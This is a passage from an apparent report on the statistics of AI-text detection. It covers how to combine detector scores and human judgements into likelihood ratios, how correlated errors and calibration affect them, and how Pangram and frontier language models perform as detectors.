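Visokay and colleagues made these counts for several pairs of detectors. Open Pangram is a freely available detector, trained on labelled examples, from the company that makes Pangram. Binoculars compares how predictable a text is to two language models. The human texts were English web pages from before 2022, and the AI texts came from RAID, a public test collection.

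| Pair and texts | Number of texts | Both flag, observed | Both flag, if independent | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram and Binoculars, human | 1,769,938 | 5,278 | 5,422 | 0.97 |
| Open Pangram and Binoculars, AI | 2,891 | 1,670 | 1,512 | 1.10 |
| Open Pangram and Pangram 4, AI | 2,891 | 2,004 | 1,818 | 1.10 |

Open Pangram and Binoculars made practically independent errors on human pages, but they tended to catch the same AI texts. A flag from both is therefore slightly stronger evidence than multiplying their separate likelihood ratios (LRs) would suggest, with an LR of about 194 instead of 171. Most of the AI texts came from 2023-era models, so the size of the LR may not apply to a page written today.

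When two detectors both fail to flag a text, that is weaker evidence of human authorship than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Open Pangram missed 28.0% of the AI texts and Binoculars missed 27.3%. If their errors were independent, they would both have missed the same 7.6% of the texts, but the actual share was about 13%. An AI text missed by one detector is more likely than average to be missed by the other.

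Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector, missed 36% of the AI texts that Open Pangram missed but only 4% of those Open Pangram caught. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their main calculation because including it would "count the same evidence twice". That objection is strongest when neither detector flags a text. In a separate sample of 20,100 pages from before 2022, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 1,593 pages, and Pangram 4 flagged none of those. By the 3/n rule, Pangram 4 would repeat at most about 0.19% of Open Pangram's false flags, while it confirmed 96% of the correct ones on RAID. On these figures, a flag from Pangram 4 after one from Open Pangram has an LR of at least 500. Two detectors from the same company can therefore give closely related results on AI texts while one still corrects the other's false flags.

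Small correlations matter a great deal when errors are rare. If two detectors each have an FPR of 1%, independent errors would make them both flag 1 human text in 10,000. With a correlation of only 0.05 between their flags on human texts, the share is:

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.06%

This is six times as many double flags, which would reduce an LR of 8,100 to about 1,400. A test on 1,000 human texts would probably find no double flags if the errors were independent, and quite possibly none if they were correlated. If it finds none, the analyst can claim only that the rate of double flags is below about 0.3%. For detectors that independently catch 90% of AI texts, that gives an LR of at least 270.

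Averaging over many kinds of text can also hide a relationship between two detectors' errors. On English-only pages, Binoculars wrongly flagged 6.9% of the shortest and 1.3% of the longest, while Open Pangram wrongly flagged 3.7% and 5.9%. Because Binoculars erred more on short pages and Open Pangram more on long ones, their errors could look unrelated overall even if they were somewhat related among pages of the same length. Shared errors should therefore be counted on texts like the disputed one.

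A reader's judgement needs the same check. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely 100 essays were to be AI-written, and GPTZero had labelled 67.8% of the essays they rated on the AI side as AI. In a sample split about equally, that corresponds to an LR of roughly 2. But this cannot be multiplied by the LR of a GPTZero flag, because the study used GPTZero's labels as the standard. If GPTZero and the officers both mistook the same human essays for AI, the study would have counted the officers as right. A teacher who has already seen an essay's detector score adds even less, since the score may have influenced their judgement.

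### Grouping signs by their cause

Panels rarely have enough data to measure every relationship between signs, but they can ask which signs have a common cause. Suppose a checklist has five signs of polished prose, and 10% of the honest students in a class run their drafts through a rewriting tool. Each sign appears in 80% of those students' essays, 20% of other honest students' essays, and 80% of chatbot essays. Within each of these three groups, the signs are independent.

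Across all honest essays, each sign appears in 26%, so its LR is 80/26, or 3.1. Multiplying five of them gives about 276. But the share of honest essays with all five signs is:

0.1 × 0.8⁵ + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 3.3%

The share of chatbot essays with all five signs is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, so the correct likelihood ratio is only 9.9. More signs of the same kind would never raise it above 10, because one honest student in ten writes essays that look just like a chatbot's. In general, the limit is 1 divided by the share of honest writers to whom the innocent explanation applies.

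The panel can therefore look for a single innocent explanation for all the signs, such as a tool, a tutor, a template, a genre or formal schooling in English as a second language. It can then estimate how common that explanation is among comparable writers. If it is common, even a long list of signs is weak evidence.

The panel should next count each group of related signs once, preferably by treating the group as a single indicator and measuring how often it occurs in human and AI texts. In the invented class, "at least four of the five signs" has an LR of 9.2, which already allows for the relationship between the signs. If nobody has counts for the group, the panel can use only its strongest sign, which here has an LR of 3.1. This will usually understate the evidence, but the error is far smaller than that from multiplying the LRs of all five. As with any sign, the panel should choose the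 groups before reading the essay.

Curly quotation marks and em dashes might form one group because Word produces both. Long words, sentences of similar length and a detector's flag might form another because good prose can cause all three. A reference to a nonexistent book belongs in neither group, since word processors and good prose do not cause it. A panel can multiply the likelihood ratios of different groups if it has good reason to think their causes are unrelated.

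Evidence of a different kind is worth more than another sign from the same group. Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions consider drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation. But this evidence can still share a cause with the style. Suppose an essay's revision history shows that the whole text was pasted in at once, which happens with 70% of chatbot essays and 10% of honest ones. The LR appears to be 7. But in the invented class, 99% of the honest essays with all five signs come from students who used the rewriting tool. If those students also paste in their finished text 70% of the time, the paste adds almost nothing to the five signs.

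A record of gradual work distinguishes the two explanations much better. If 60% of the tool's users have a file showing hours of typing and revision before they polished the text, but only 5% of students who submit chatbot essays have one, such a file has an LR of 1/12. Combined with the five signs, the LR is about 0.8, slightly in favour of the student.

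## Methods for combining scores and checking the result

Grouping signs by cause works for a panel with five signs and little data. Researchers who have a dozen detector scores for thousands of texts of known origin can measure how much the detectors overlap and combine the scores accordingly.

Researchers mostly compare such methods by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. If two AI texts score 3 and 5, and three human texts score 1, 2 and 4, the AI text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves. The AUC therefore doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate.

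### Voting

The simplest method is a majority vote. If five detectors each judge 80% of texts correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is correct on about 94%. Majority votes among real detectors do worse. Voting failed to help in the 14-detector test by Li and colleagues, and shared errors were probably not the only reason. Eleven of the 14 detectors flagged fewer than half of the AI texts, so an AI text rarely got the eight flags needed for a majority, and the vote caught only 37.1% of the AI texts.

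A yes-or-no vote also ignores how strong each score is, since a text just over the threshold counts as much as one far beyond it. "Soft" voting averages the scores instead. *DWT-Fusion* (Özdaş and Osmanoğlu, 2026) tested both kinds, with equal weights and with weights set on a separate calibration sample. Its scores all measure how sharply the probability of successive tokens (words or parts of words) fluctuates along a text. On three test collections, the best weighted vote had AUCs of 0.992, 0.848 and 0.747, compared with 0.987, 0.819 and 0.714 for the best single score. The gains are modest, as expected when every score comes from the same kind of measurement.

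### A weighted sum

Averaging scores, like adding them, helps less when they are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of three scores has two thirds of the variance of one, compared with one third if they were independent. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf, 2025) therefore combines three different kinds of detector: a trained classifier, a score based on how a text's probability changes when a program rewords it, and a model of style features. Their weights, chosen by trying every set in steps of 0.05, are about 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The combination reached an AUC of 0.978, but on text from older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

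A weighted average of percentages isn't a likelihood ratio. Logistic regression comes closer, because it works with the logarithm of the odds:

ln(odds of AI) = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the detectors' scores. Fitting finds the weights w and the constant b that make the known origins of the training texts most probable. It handles correlated scores by fitting all the weights together, so each weight reflects what its score adds to the others.

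Take two detectors whose scores follow bell curves with a variance of 1 among human texts and among AI texts. The AI average is 2 points above the human average for the first detector and 1 point above for the second. If ρ is the correlation between the scores within each group, the best weights are:

w₁ = (2 − ρ) / (1 − ρ²)

w₂ = (1 − 2ρ) / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation | Weight of the stronger detector | Weight of the weaker detector |
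|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | −0.8 |

Multiplying the two LRs gives the detectors weights of 2 and 1 regardless of their correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the weaker detector is useful alone (AUC 0.76) but adds nothing to the stronger one. At 0.7 its weight is negative, because its score is now mainly useful for estimating the error the two detectors share, which the formula subtracts. When all detectors are equally good and equally correlated, the weights shrink by the correction factor from the previous section.

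The constant b depends on the share of training texts that were AI-generated. If one in ten was, the fitted odds include prior odds of 1 to 9, so an analyst has to multiply them by 9 to get the likelihood ratio. If half were AI-generated, the fitted odds equal the likelihood ratio.

Li and colleagues combined the yes-or-no flags of their 14 detectors with logistic regression, which they called weighted voting. They did not allow negative weights, so the method could not subtract shared errors as in the last row of the table. It had the highest precision of any method they tried, with 79.7% of its flags correct. Its recall (another name for the TPR) was 26.2%, so it missed almost three quarters of the AI texts.

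Fitted weights also depend on the texts used to fit them. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that a logistic regression trained on one collection of questions and answers had an AUC of 0.888 on that collection and 0.741 on another. A random forest, a more flexible method that averages many decision trees, did better on the collection it was trained on and worse on the other. When trained on the second collection, it had an AUC of 0.962 there and 0.634 on the first.

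### FIBER, a model with a hidden property

Using one set of weights assumes that each detector is equally reliable on every text. The rewriting-tool example in the previous section broke that assumption because the five signs were misleading mainly on essays from one hidden group of students. Li and colleagues' method, FIBER, includes a hidden property of this kind in its calculation.

It starts with the score of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT. At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The detector takes the logarithm of the probability of the token actually there and subtracts the average logarithm for tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. It sums these differences and divides by the square root of their summed variances:

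score = Σ (ln p(actual token) − expected ln p) / √(Σ variance of ln p)

Suppose the model gives "mat" a probability of 60%, "floor" 30% and "roof" 10%. The expected logarithm is −0.90. "Mat" has a logarithm of −0.51, so it contributes the difference, +0.39, while "roof" contributes −1.40. Over 100 such positions, a text that follows the model's percentages exactly scores 0. A text that uses the most likely token 75 times, the second 20 times and the third 5 times scores about 2.8. Chatbots have tended to favour likely tokens, so a high score is evidence that AI wrote the text.

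FIBER turns the score into a likelihood ratio (LR) by fitting one bell curve to the scores of known AI texts and another to the scores of known human texts. The LR is the height of the first curve at the new text's score divided by the height of the second at the same score.

Next, FIBER uses the yes-or-no flags of the 13 other detectors. Li and colleagues left out Fast-DetectGPT's own flag so as not to use the same score twice. They borrowed a model from educational testing, item response theory, in which the detectors are the pupils and the texts are the exam questions:

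P(detector is right about the text) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the detector's ability, b is the text's difficulty, and a is how sharply the text separates strong detectors from weak ones. If a is 1 and ability exceeds difficulty by 1, the detector is right 73% of the time. If ability falls short by 1, it is right 27% of the time. In FIBER each quantity is a list of five numbers, so a text can be difficult for some detectors and easy for others. A difficult human text is one that many detectors wrongly flag.

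Nobody can measure a new text's difficulty without knowing whether the detectors were right. FIBER therefore draws 2,000 plausible sets of values for a and b from those fitted to known AI texts, calculates the probability of the observed 13 flags for each, and averages the results. It repeats this with values fitted to human texts and divides the first average by the second. The averaging treats the detectors' errors as related. Once six detectors have flagged a text, it may well be a difficult human one, so a seventh flag adds less evidence than it would on its own.

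The final step adds three terms:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + ln(LR of the Fast-DetectGPT score) + ln(LR of the 13 flags)

The sum is valid only if the score and the flags are independent once the text's true origin is known. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some dependence may remain, because both come from the same text, and that the resulting probabilities may not be fully calibrated. The assumption looks doubtful because most of the 13 detectors, like the score, measure how a language model predicts the text, and the hidden property links the flags to each other but not to the score.

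The prior is 50% because half of the benchmark's texts were human, so the first term is zero. FIBER's probability, like any score that assumes an even prior, is too high for a class where AI essays are rare. A probability of 86% would fall to 24% if AI wrote 5% of the essays.

### How FIBER performed

The benchmark mixed scientific papers, stories, news and restaurant reviews with AI versions written by four models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues fitted each method on four fifths of the texts and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been used for testing. FIBER's AUC was 0.664, a clear improvement on the 0.600 for the Fast-DetectGPT score alone, but still much closer to guessing (0.5) than to perfect separation (1.0).

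The table shows how strong a flag from each method is as evidence. In a balanced benchmark, the likelihood ratio (LR) of a flag is the method's precision divided by 1 minus that precision.

| Method | Precision | Recall | FPR | LR of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT alone | 0.706 | 0.301 | 12.5% | 2.4 |
| Majority vote | 0.695 | 0.371 | 16.3% | 2.3 |
| Weighted voting | 0.797 | 0.262 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
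| FIBER | 0.642 | 0.542 | 30.2% | 1.8 |

FIBER caught the most AI texts but also wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones, so its flag is the weakest evidence of the four. Weighted voting would be the better choice here for an accusation, although its flag raises a prior probability of 5% to only 17%. FIBER's continuous probability can carry more information than its flag if the size of that probability is reliable.

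Most of the improvement came from particular kinds of writing. The AUC rose from 0.681 to 0.823 on scientific papers, but only from 0.673 to 0.694 on stories. Individual detectors varied even more across kinds of writing. One called Rank correctly classified 79.5% of the scientific texts, more than FIBER's 75.1%, but only 51.3% of the stories. Dropping the three slowest of the 13 detectors reduced FIBER's overall AUC only to 0.651. Li and colleagues did not test whether the hidden property caused the gain or a simpler way of combining the flags would have done as well.

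Two methods that had learned detectors' reliability from the benchmark did worse than simpler methods on unfamiliar data, where what they had learned no longer held. Li and colleagues tested them on 812 human texts and 900 texts by the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. FIBER had an AUC of 0.889, compared with 0.922 for Fast-DetectGPT alone. Weighted voting classified 73.8% of the texts correctly, compared with 79.3% for a plain majority vote.

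A variant, FIBER-Stream, recovered part of the loss, with an AUC of 0.911. It estimates the two bell curves from the new batch of texts without knowing which are AI-generated. But it still assumes that half of them are, so in a class with very few AI essays it could fit the "AI" curve largely to human-written ones.

### Adding up the evidence inside one text

Each detector's score is itself a combination of hundreds of token scores, usually their average. Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log-Likelihood, Simpson's Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text* that averaging can hide most of the signal.

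Simpson's paradox is a pattern that appears in separate groups but disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose hospital A saves 99% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones, while hospital B saves 97% and 70%. A is better at both, but if A treats 20 mild and 80 severe cases and B treats 80 mild and 20 severe, A saves about 84% overall and B about 92%, so B looks better.

Something similar happens with tokens. Kempton and colleagues compared human texts with texts by GPT-5.4 and grouped the tokens by the internal state of the language model used for detection. On average, GPT-5.4's tokens were slightly more predictable, but in some groups the human tokens were more predictable. Predictability differed more between groups than between human and AI text. In an invented example, if AI tokens score 1 point above human tokens at half of the positions and 1 point below at the other half,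 the averages are identical even though every position provides evidence.

One method calibrates each token's score before adding the scores up. A small neural network uses the context to predict how scores would be distributed in human text and in AI text. The method takes the logarithm of the ratio of the actual score's probabilities under these two distributions, then sums the logarithms over the text. For GPT-5.4 text, this raised the AUC of a token-by-token version of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.63 to 0.85, and that of a simple measure of improbability from 0.56 to 0.92. The comparison somewhat favours the calibrated scores, because the networks were trained on labelled texts by the same AI model they were tested on, while the original scores need no such training. An analyst seldom knows which model to train for.

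Better methods are increasingly needed because the older signal has weakened. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.96 on text from GPT-3.5 but only 0.62 on text from GPT-5.4. Kempton and colleagues attribute the drop to newer models being less overconfident in their choice of words.

Leaving out some tokens can also help. On a collection of news articles, *When Less is More* (2026) reports an improvement of more than 15% after discarding the 60% of tokens where the next word was nearly certain, since a person and an AI would usually write the same word there. Discarding too many makes the score less stable because fewer tokens remain to average out chance variation.

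Token scores may also not be independent, so adding them can overstate the evidence. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring tokens have similar scores and that scores fluctuate most at the start of a text. A run of ten high scores is therefore weaker evidence than ten high scores scattered through an essay. The paper's method moves each token's score closer to its neighbours' scores, and moves it less near the start.

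### Five human readers

Voting works much better when the voters make different mistakes. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five freelancers who often used chatbots for writing judged 300 non-fiction articles. Half came from American publications, and AI models wrote the other half to the same titles. In some batches, a model had paraphrased the AI articles or written them to avoid known signs of AI. The table gives each reader's results, with the LR of a flag calculated from the two rates.

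| Reader | TPR | FPR | LR of a flag | Typical clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 15 | Names that AI favours, such as Emily and Sarah |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 7 | AI vocabulary, grammar, groups of three |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 30 | Grammar, groups of three |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 16 | Flow and specific detail |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 70 | Whether quotations sound natural |

The majority of the five was wrong about one article in 300. It missed one AI article and flagged no human ones.

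This is almost exactly the result we would expect if the readers' errors were independent. Given their individual error rates, the chance that at least three of the five miss the same AI article is about 0.8%, or 1.2 articles in 150. The chance that at least three flag the same human article is about 0.1%, or 0.2 articles in 150. If the readers' mistakes had overlapped as much as possible, the majority would have missed 10 AI articles and flagged 9 human ones. The result is therefore much closer to independence than to shared error, and the different clues in the table plausibly explain why.

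The overlap may be greater for other kinds of writing. All the human articles were professionally edited, so the study didn't test student essays or second-language writing, where a single cause could mislead several readers. The readers were also a select group, since Russell and colleagues recruited four of them for their similarity to an early participant who had done almost perfectly. Four other participants, who did not use chatbots for writing, caught 56.7% of the AI articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged 51.7% of the human ones. Their flags had an LR of about 1.1, though these participants were nearly as confident as the experts.

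A majority vote can also fail when the AI model changes. Reader 3 identified 28 of 30 paraphrased articles by GPT-4o but only 5 of 30 by OpenAI's o1-pro, because o1-pro used contractions and slang, which the reader took as signs of a human author. The other four readers made up for these errors, but the vote would have failed if all five had treated informality as a sign of human writing.

### Calibration and Cllr

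However an analyst combines the evidence, the result has to be well calibrated. Barlow and colleagues compare calibration to weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they gave a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a method that reports a likelihood ratio of 10 is well calibrated if that result is ten times as common among AI texts as among human texts.

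Analysts usually calibrate with a logistic regression whose only input is the raw score. Fitting it to texts of known origin gives a factor to multiply the score by and a constant to add, which convert the score into a log LR. The texts of known origin have to resemble the disputed one, though Barlow and colleagues note that there is no clear rule for how closely. Without that resemblance, calibration can fail badly. In *Detecting the Machine*, the random forest gave AI texts an average probability of being AI of 78% when they came from its own collection and 29% when they came from the other.

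The AUC cannot reveal such a failure, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Forensic researchers use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over AI texts + average of log₂(1 + LR) over human texts]

Each text adds a penalty, which is small if its LR strongly supports the truth and grows as the LR more strongly supports the wrong side. A method that always reports an LR of 1 has a Cllr of 1, since log₂ 2 = 1. A Cllr below 1 means the LRs are informative, and a Cllr above 1 means people would do better to ignore them.

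The table gives worked examples for four texts. The last two columns show the results of counting the same evidence six times, which raises every LR to the sixth power.

| Text | LR | Penalty | LR, counted six times | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 0.07 | 64 million | 0.00 |
| AI | 4 | 0.32 | 4,096 | 0.00 |
| Human | 1/10 | 0.14 | 1 in a million | 0.00 |
| Human | 2 | 1.58 | 64 | 6.02 |
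| **Cllr** | | **0.53** | | **1.51** |

The AUC is 1 in both cases, because both AI texts score higher than both human texts. But the first method gives weak false evidence that one of the human texts is AI-generated, and the second makes that false evidence strong.

Forensic researchers have not agreed on what counts as a good Cllr, so it is most useful for comparing methods on the same texts.

### Long and repetitive texts

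Overcounting of this kind happens in practice. In a July 2026 study, Barlow and colleagues examined LambdaG, a method for deciding whether a particular person wrote a text. LambdaG calculates how much more probable each token is under a model of that person's grammar than under models of other people's, and adds up the logarithms. A sum of 4 would mean an LR of 10,000, but many sums were between 50 and 100, and the largest was above 3,300. Before calibration, the Cllr was above 1 on every collection in the original tests.

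The sum treats every token as new evidence, but people repeat phrases they favour, and the tenth use is much weaker evidence than the first. An impostor can exploit the sum by overusing a habit of the person they imitate. Jamie Starbuck had noticed that his wife Debbie used many semicolons, and when he impersonated her in writing, he used even more than she did. A plain sum would count each extra semicolon as further evidence that she was the author.

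Barlow and colleagues tested two simple corrections:

corrected score = raw score / √(number of tokens)

corrected score = raw score × (number of words used only once / number of tokens)

The first correction adjusts for length and the second for repetition. Both use word counts taken after topic words are replaced with labels such as "noun", so a text has fewer unique words than it appears to. For an invented text of 900 tokens with a raw score of 60, the first correction gives 60/30, or 2, an LR of 100. If 45 of the words occur only once, the second gives 60 × 0.05, or 3, an LR of 1,000. The two corrections can therefore give LRs that differ by a factor of ten for the same text.

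Across 15 collections, from academic papers to text messages, the second correction did at least as well as the usual calibration in 45.4% of tests, measured by Cllr, and the first did so in 25.2%. Neither correction needs separate calibration texts, which was an advantage when few were available. With only 40 or 60 calibration cases, the usual method sometimes produced a Cllr above 1, but it was generally better with long texts.

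Barlow and colleagues have not proved mathematically why the corrections work, and they tested them only on authorship in English. The same problem should affect AI detectors that add up token evidence, including Kempton and colleagues' local calibration. But an analyst would have to test the corrections on AI text before using them for detection.

### The largest LR that a test can support

Even a well-calibrated method can produce a stronger result than its test data can support. If all five expert readers flag an article, multiplying the LRs in their table gives about 3.6 million. This implies that all five would flag only one human article in 7.8 million, but the study had only 150 human articles. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate would take more than 23 million human articles, with none flagged by all five readers.

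With no false flags in 150, the majority vote's true FPR could still be as high as 2%. Its LR is therefore at least about 50, but we can't tell from the data how much higher it might be.

Fitted curves can also give an LR higher than the test data support. If a detector's scores average 0 for human texts and 2 for AI texts, with a variance of 1 for both, the two bell curves give an LR of about 22,000 at a score of 6. In a test on 150 human texts, the highest human score would typically be between 2 and 3, so that LR depends entirely on the assumption that the curves keep their shape beyond the data. An analyst can avoid this by capping the reported LR at what the test supports. Kempton and colleagues suggest a similar cap on each token, so that a few extreme values don't decide the result for a whole text.

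The table shows how many human texts a detector that catches 90% of AI texts must check without a false flag to support a given likelihood ratio (LR).

| LR to support | Human texts needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 33 |
| 100 | about 330 |
| 1,000 | about 3,300 |
| 1,881 | about 6,300 |

The last figure is the LR that a panel needs to move from a 1% prior to 95% certainty. The 6,300 texts would also have to come from many different writers, because 63 essays from each of 100 students would reflect the habits of only 100 people.

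## How strong a current detector's verdict is

With the methods in the previous section, an analyst has to gather scores and fit weights. Trained detectors and the newest language models now do much of this internally. They assess wording, punctuation and structure together and return a single verdict, which is usually more accurate than a person's. In the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, five officers who judged essays by eye reached an AUC of only 0.70, measured against GPTZero's labels.

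Someone who can run a good detector on the text seldom needs to combine signs in the wording by hand. Adding those signs to the detector's verdict can overstate the evidence, because a detector that flags an essay has probably already responded to its em dashes and stock phrases. The person still needs to judge how strong the verdict is as evidence for the question at issue, and to weigh it with the prior and with evidence the detector doesn't use, such as a file's revision history.

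### How Pangram scores a document

Most of the recent audits include Pangram. Version 3.3.2, from May 2026, splits a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words (NeurIPS, 2026). It estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text and flags the window if that probability exceeds 0.75. The document's score is the share of windows flagged, so a 3,000-word essay with seven of its ten windows flagged scores 70%.

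That 70% is the share of windows flagged, not the probability that an AI wrote the essay. It also isn't the share of AI-written words, because a flagged window may include human sentences. The score doesn't reflect how strong each result is, since a window at 0.76 counts as much as one at 0.99, while one at 0.74 isn't counted. To turn the score into a likelihood ratio (LR), an analyst would need to know how often AI-written and human-written essays reach 70%. Multiplying seven LRs, one for each flagged window, would be wrong because the windows share a writer and an editing program, so their results are not independent.

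The score also depends on which windows are counted. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's own description of that version, sets out four bands: human up to 0.25, lightly AI-assisted up to 0.5, moderately AI-assisted up to 0.75, and AI above that. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) counts every window that Pangram does not label human. If four of an essay's ten windows fall in the AI band and three in the two assisted bands, the essay scores 40% by the usual rule, which counts only the AI band, and 70% by the book study's rule.

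A longer document is more likely to have at least one window wrongly flagged. The book study classes a book as having "light" AI text if between 0% and 25% of its windows are labeled something other than human. A novel of 80,000 words has roughly 270 windows. If Pangram wrongly flagged one human window in 1,000, and its errors were independent, about 24% of entirely human novels would have at least one flagged window. A single flagged window in a book is therefore weak evidence of AI text, much weaker than flags on most of its windows.

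Pangram 4, which replaced this version in July 2026, works differently. According to *Pangram 4* (Utomo, 2026), a software vendor's guide to the company's documentation, it labels each token as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated and merges the labels into passages of at least about two sentences. It calls a document AI if at least 80% of the characters are AI-generated, human if at least 90% are human, and mixed otherwise. Each passage also has a score, which is the probability of "AI-generated" plus half the probability of "AI-assisted". A passage scores 0.6 if its probabilities are 60% AI-generated and 40% human, but also if they are 40% AI-generated, 40% AI-assisted and 20% human.

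According to GPTZero's help page, its percentage is the program's confidence in its label for the whole text. A panel therefore needs to know which program and version produced a percentage, and how the percentage is defined, before it can use it.

### Frontier models as detectors

General-purpose language models were poor detectors until recently. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model received one document at a time and the same instructions, with no web access, examples or training for the task. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from August 2024, correctly judged whether a person or an AI wrote the prose 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%. These averages give equal weight to the four combinations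 of human or AI ideas and human or AI prose.

The instructions resemble weighing indicators by hand. The model lists each major feature, quotes the passage, notes whether it points to a human or an AI, and grades its strength as low, medium or high. It then weighs the list and estimates what share of the prose and of the ideas came from AI. A share of 0.5 or more counts as AI. Listing the observations first made the verdict more accurate, and GPT-6.1 Sol gained more than 10 percentage points at recognising human ideas in AI-written prose.

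Ten of the models judged a larger collection of 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. To measure the false positive rate (FPR), Desai and colleagues used 9,687 English documents that they were confident had been written without AI.

| Detector | Human documents wrongly flagged, of 9,687 | Fully AI documents caught |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 0 | 96.7% |
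| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 97.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 208 | 93.4% |

One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, which also gave the team free use of its detector. This could have biased the study in Pangram's favour, but the main finding is that its competitors have caught up. A detector may also have been trained on public datasets, so Desai and colleagues also tested 200 stories published or generated after the detectors' training ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the fiction in the main collection.

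The lowest false positive rates apply only to clean English text. Desai and colleagues left 2,002 human documents out of their false positive test, mostly because machine translation might have altered them. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 10 of the remaining 9,687, or about 0.1%. It flagged about 0.7% of all 11,689 human documents, or roughly 82, so it must have flagged about 3.6% of those left out. Some of those flags may be correct. But an accuser who has a web page of uncertain origin, or a text in another language, cannot rely on the 0.1% rate.

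Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly flagged 2.1% of the human documents, so its flag has an LR of about 43. Nemotron 3.5 caught only 56% of the fully AI documents. A verdict from "an AI" therefore means little unless you know which model gave it. In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta was mocked for asking Claude whether a prize-winning story was AI-written. A verdict from the best models released since then would have been far better evidence, though still not proof.

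A panel that counts both a detector's verdict and the reasons it lists for that verdict would be counting the same evidence twice. In 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text showed it was written before language models existed. Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, and at most four of Claude's verdicts changed, no more than when they ran the same test twice. Claude seems to have cited the dates to justify its verdicts without basing the verdicts on them.

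Identifying which AI wrote a text is also much harder than detecting that an AI wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for almost all texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of texts by the other eight companies' models. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

### What a clean test proves

The 3/n rule, which earlier sections used, gives the highest FPR that a test without wrong flags leaves open. It follows from a short calculation. If a detector's true FPR is f and its errors are independent, the probability of no wrong flags in n human texts is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest f that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

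(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The same reasoning gives about 4.7/n after one wrong flag and 6.3/n after two.

Allaham and Diakopoulos checked Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts before using Pangram on the sources that AI search tools cite. Neither detector made a mistake. This shows only that the FPR is below about 1.5%, so the LR of a flag is at least about 100% / 1.5%, or 67. An LR of 67 raises a prior of 1% to a posterior of only 40%.

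The table applies the rule to this and four later tests on human writing. The last column is the LR each test supports if the detector catches every AI text. A true positive rate of 97% would lower it by only 3%.

| Test of human texts | Detector | Wrong flags | Highest plausible FPR | LR of a flag, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Pangram, GPTZero | 0 of 200 | 1.5% | 67 |
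| Karr and colleagues | Pangram 3.2, GPTZero | 0 of 306 | 0.98% | 102 |
| Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 0.61% | 165 |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 0.031% | 3,200 |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 0.031% | 3,200 |

The test on 20,100 web pages supports as high an LR as the test on 9,687 documents, even though the detector wrongly flagged two of the pages. The size of a test often matters more than a perfect score. An LR of 3,200 raises a prior of 1% to 97%. A panel needs an LR of 1,881 to go from 1% to 95%, and the larger tests support that.

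The rule assumes that the texts are independent. Epoch AI, a research group, took its 495 passages from 99 well-known writers, five from each, and noted that they are not fully independent. If a detector's errors depend mainly on the writer, the test has closer to 99 independent cases than 495. The FPR could then be as high as 3%, which supports an LR of only 33.

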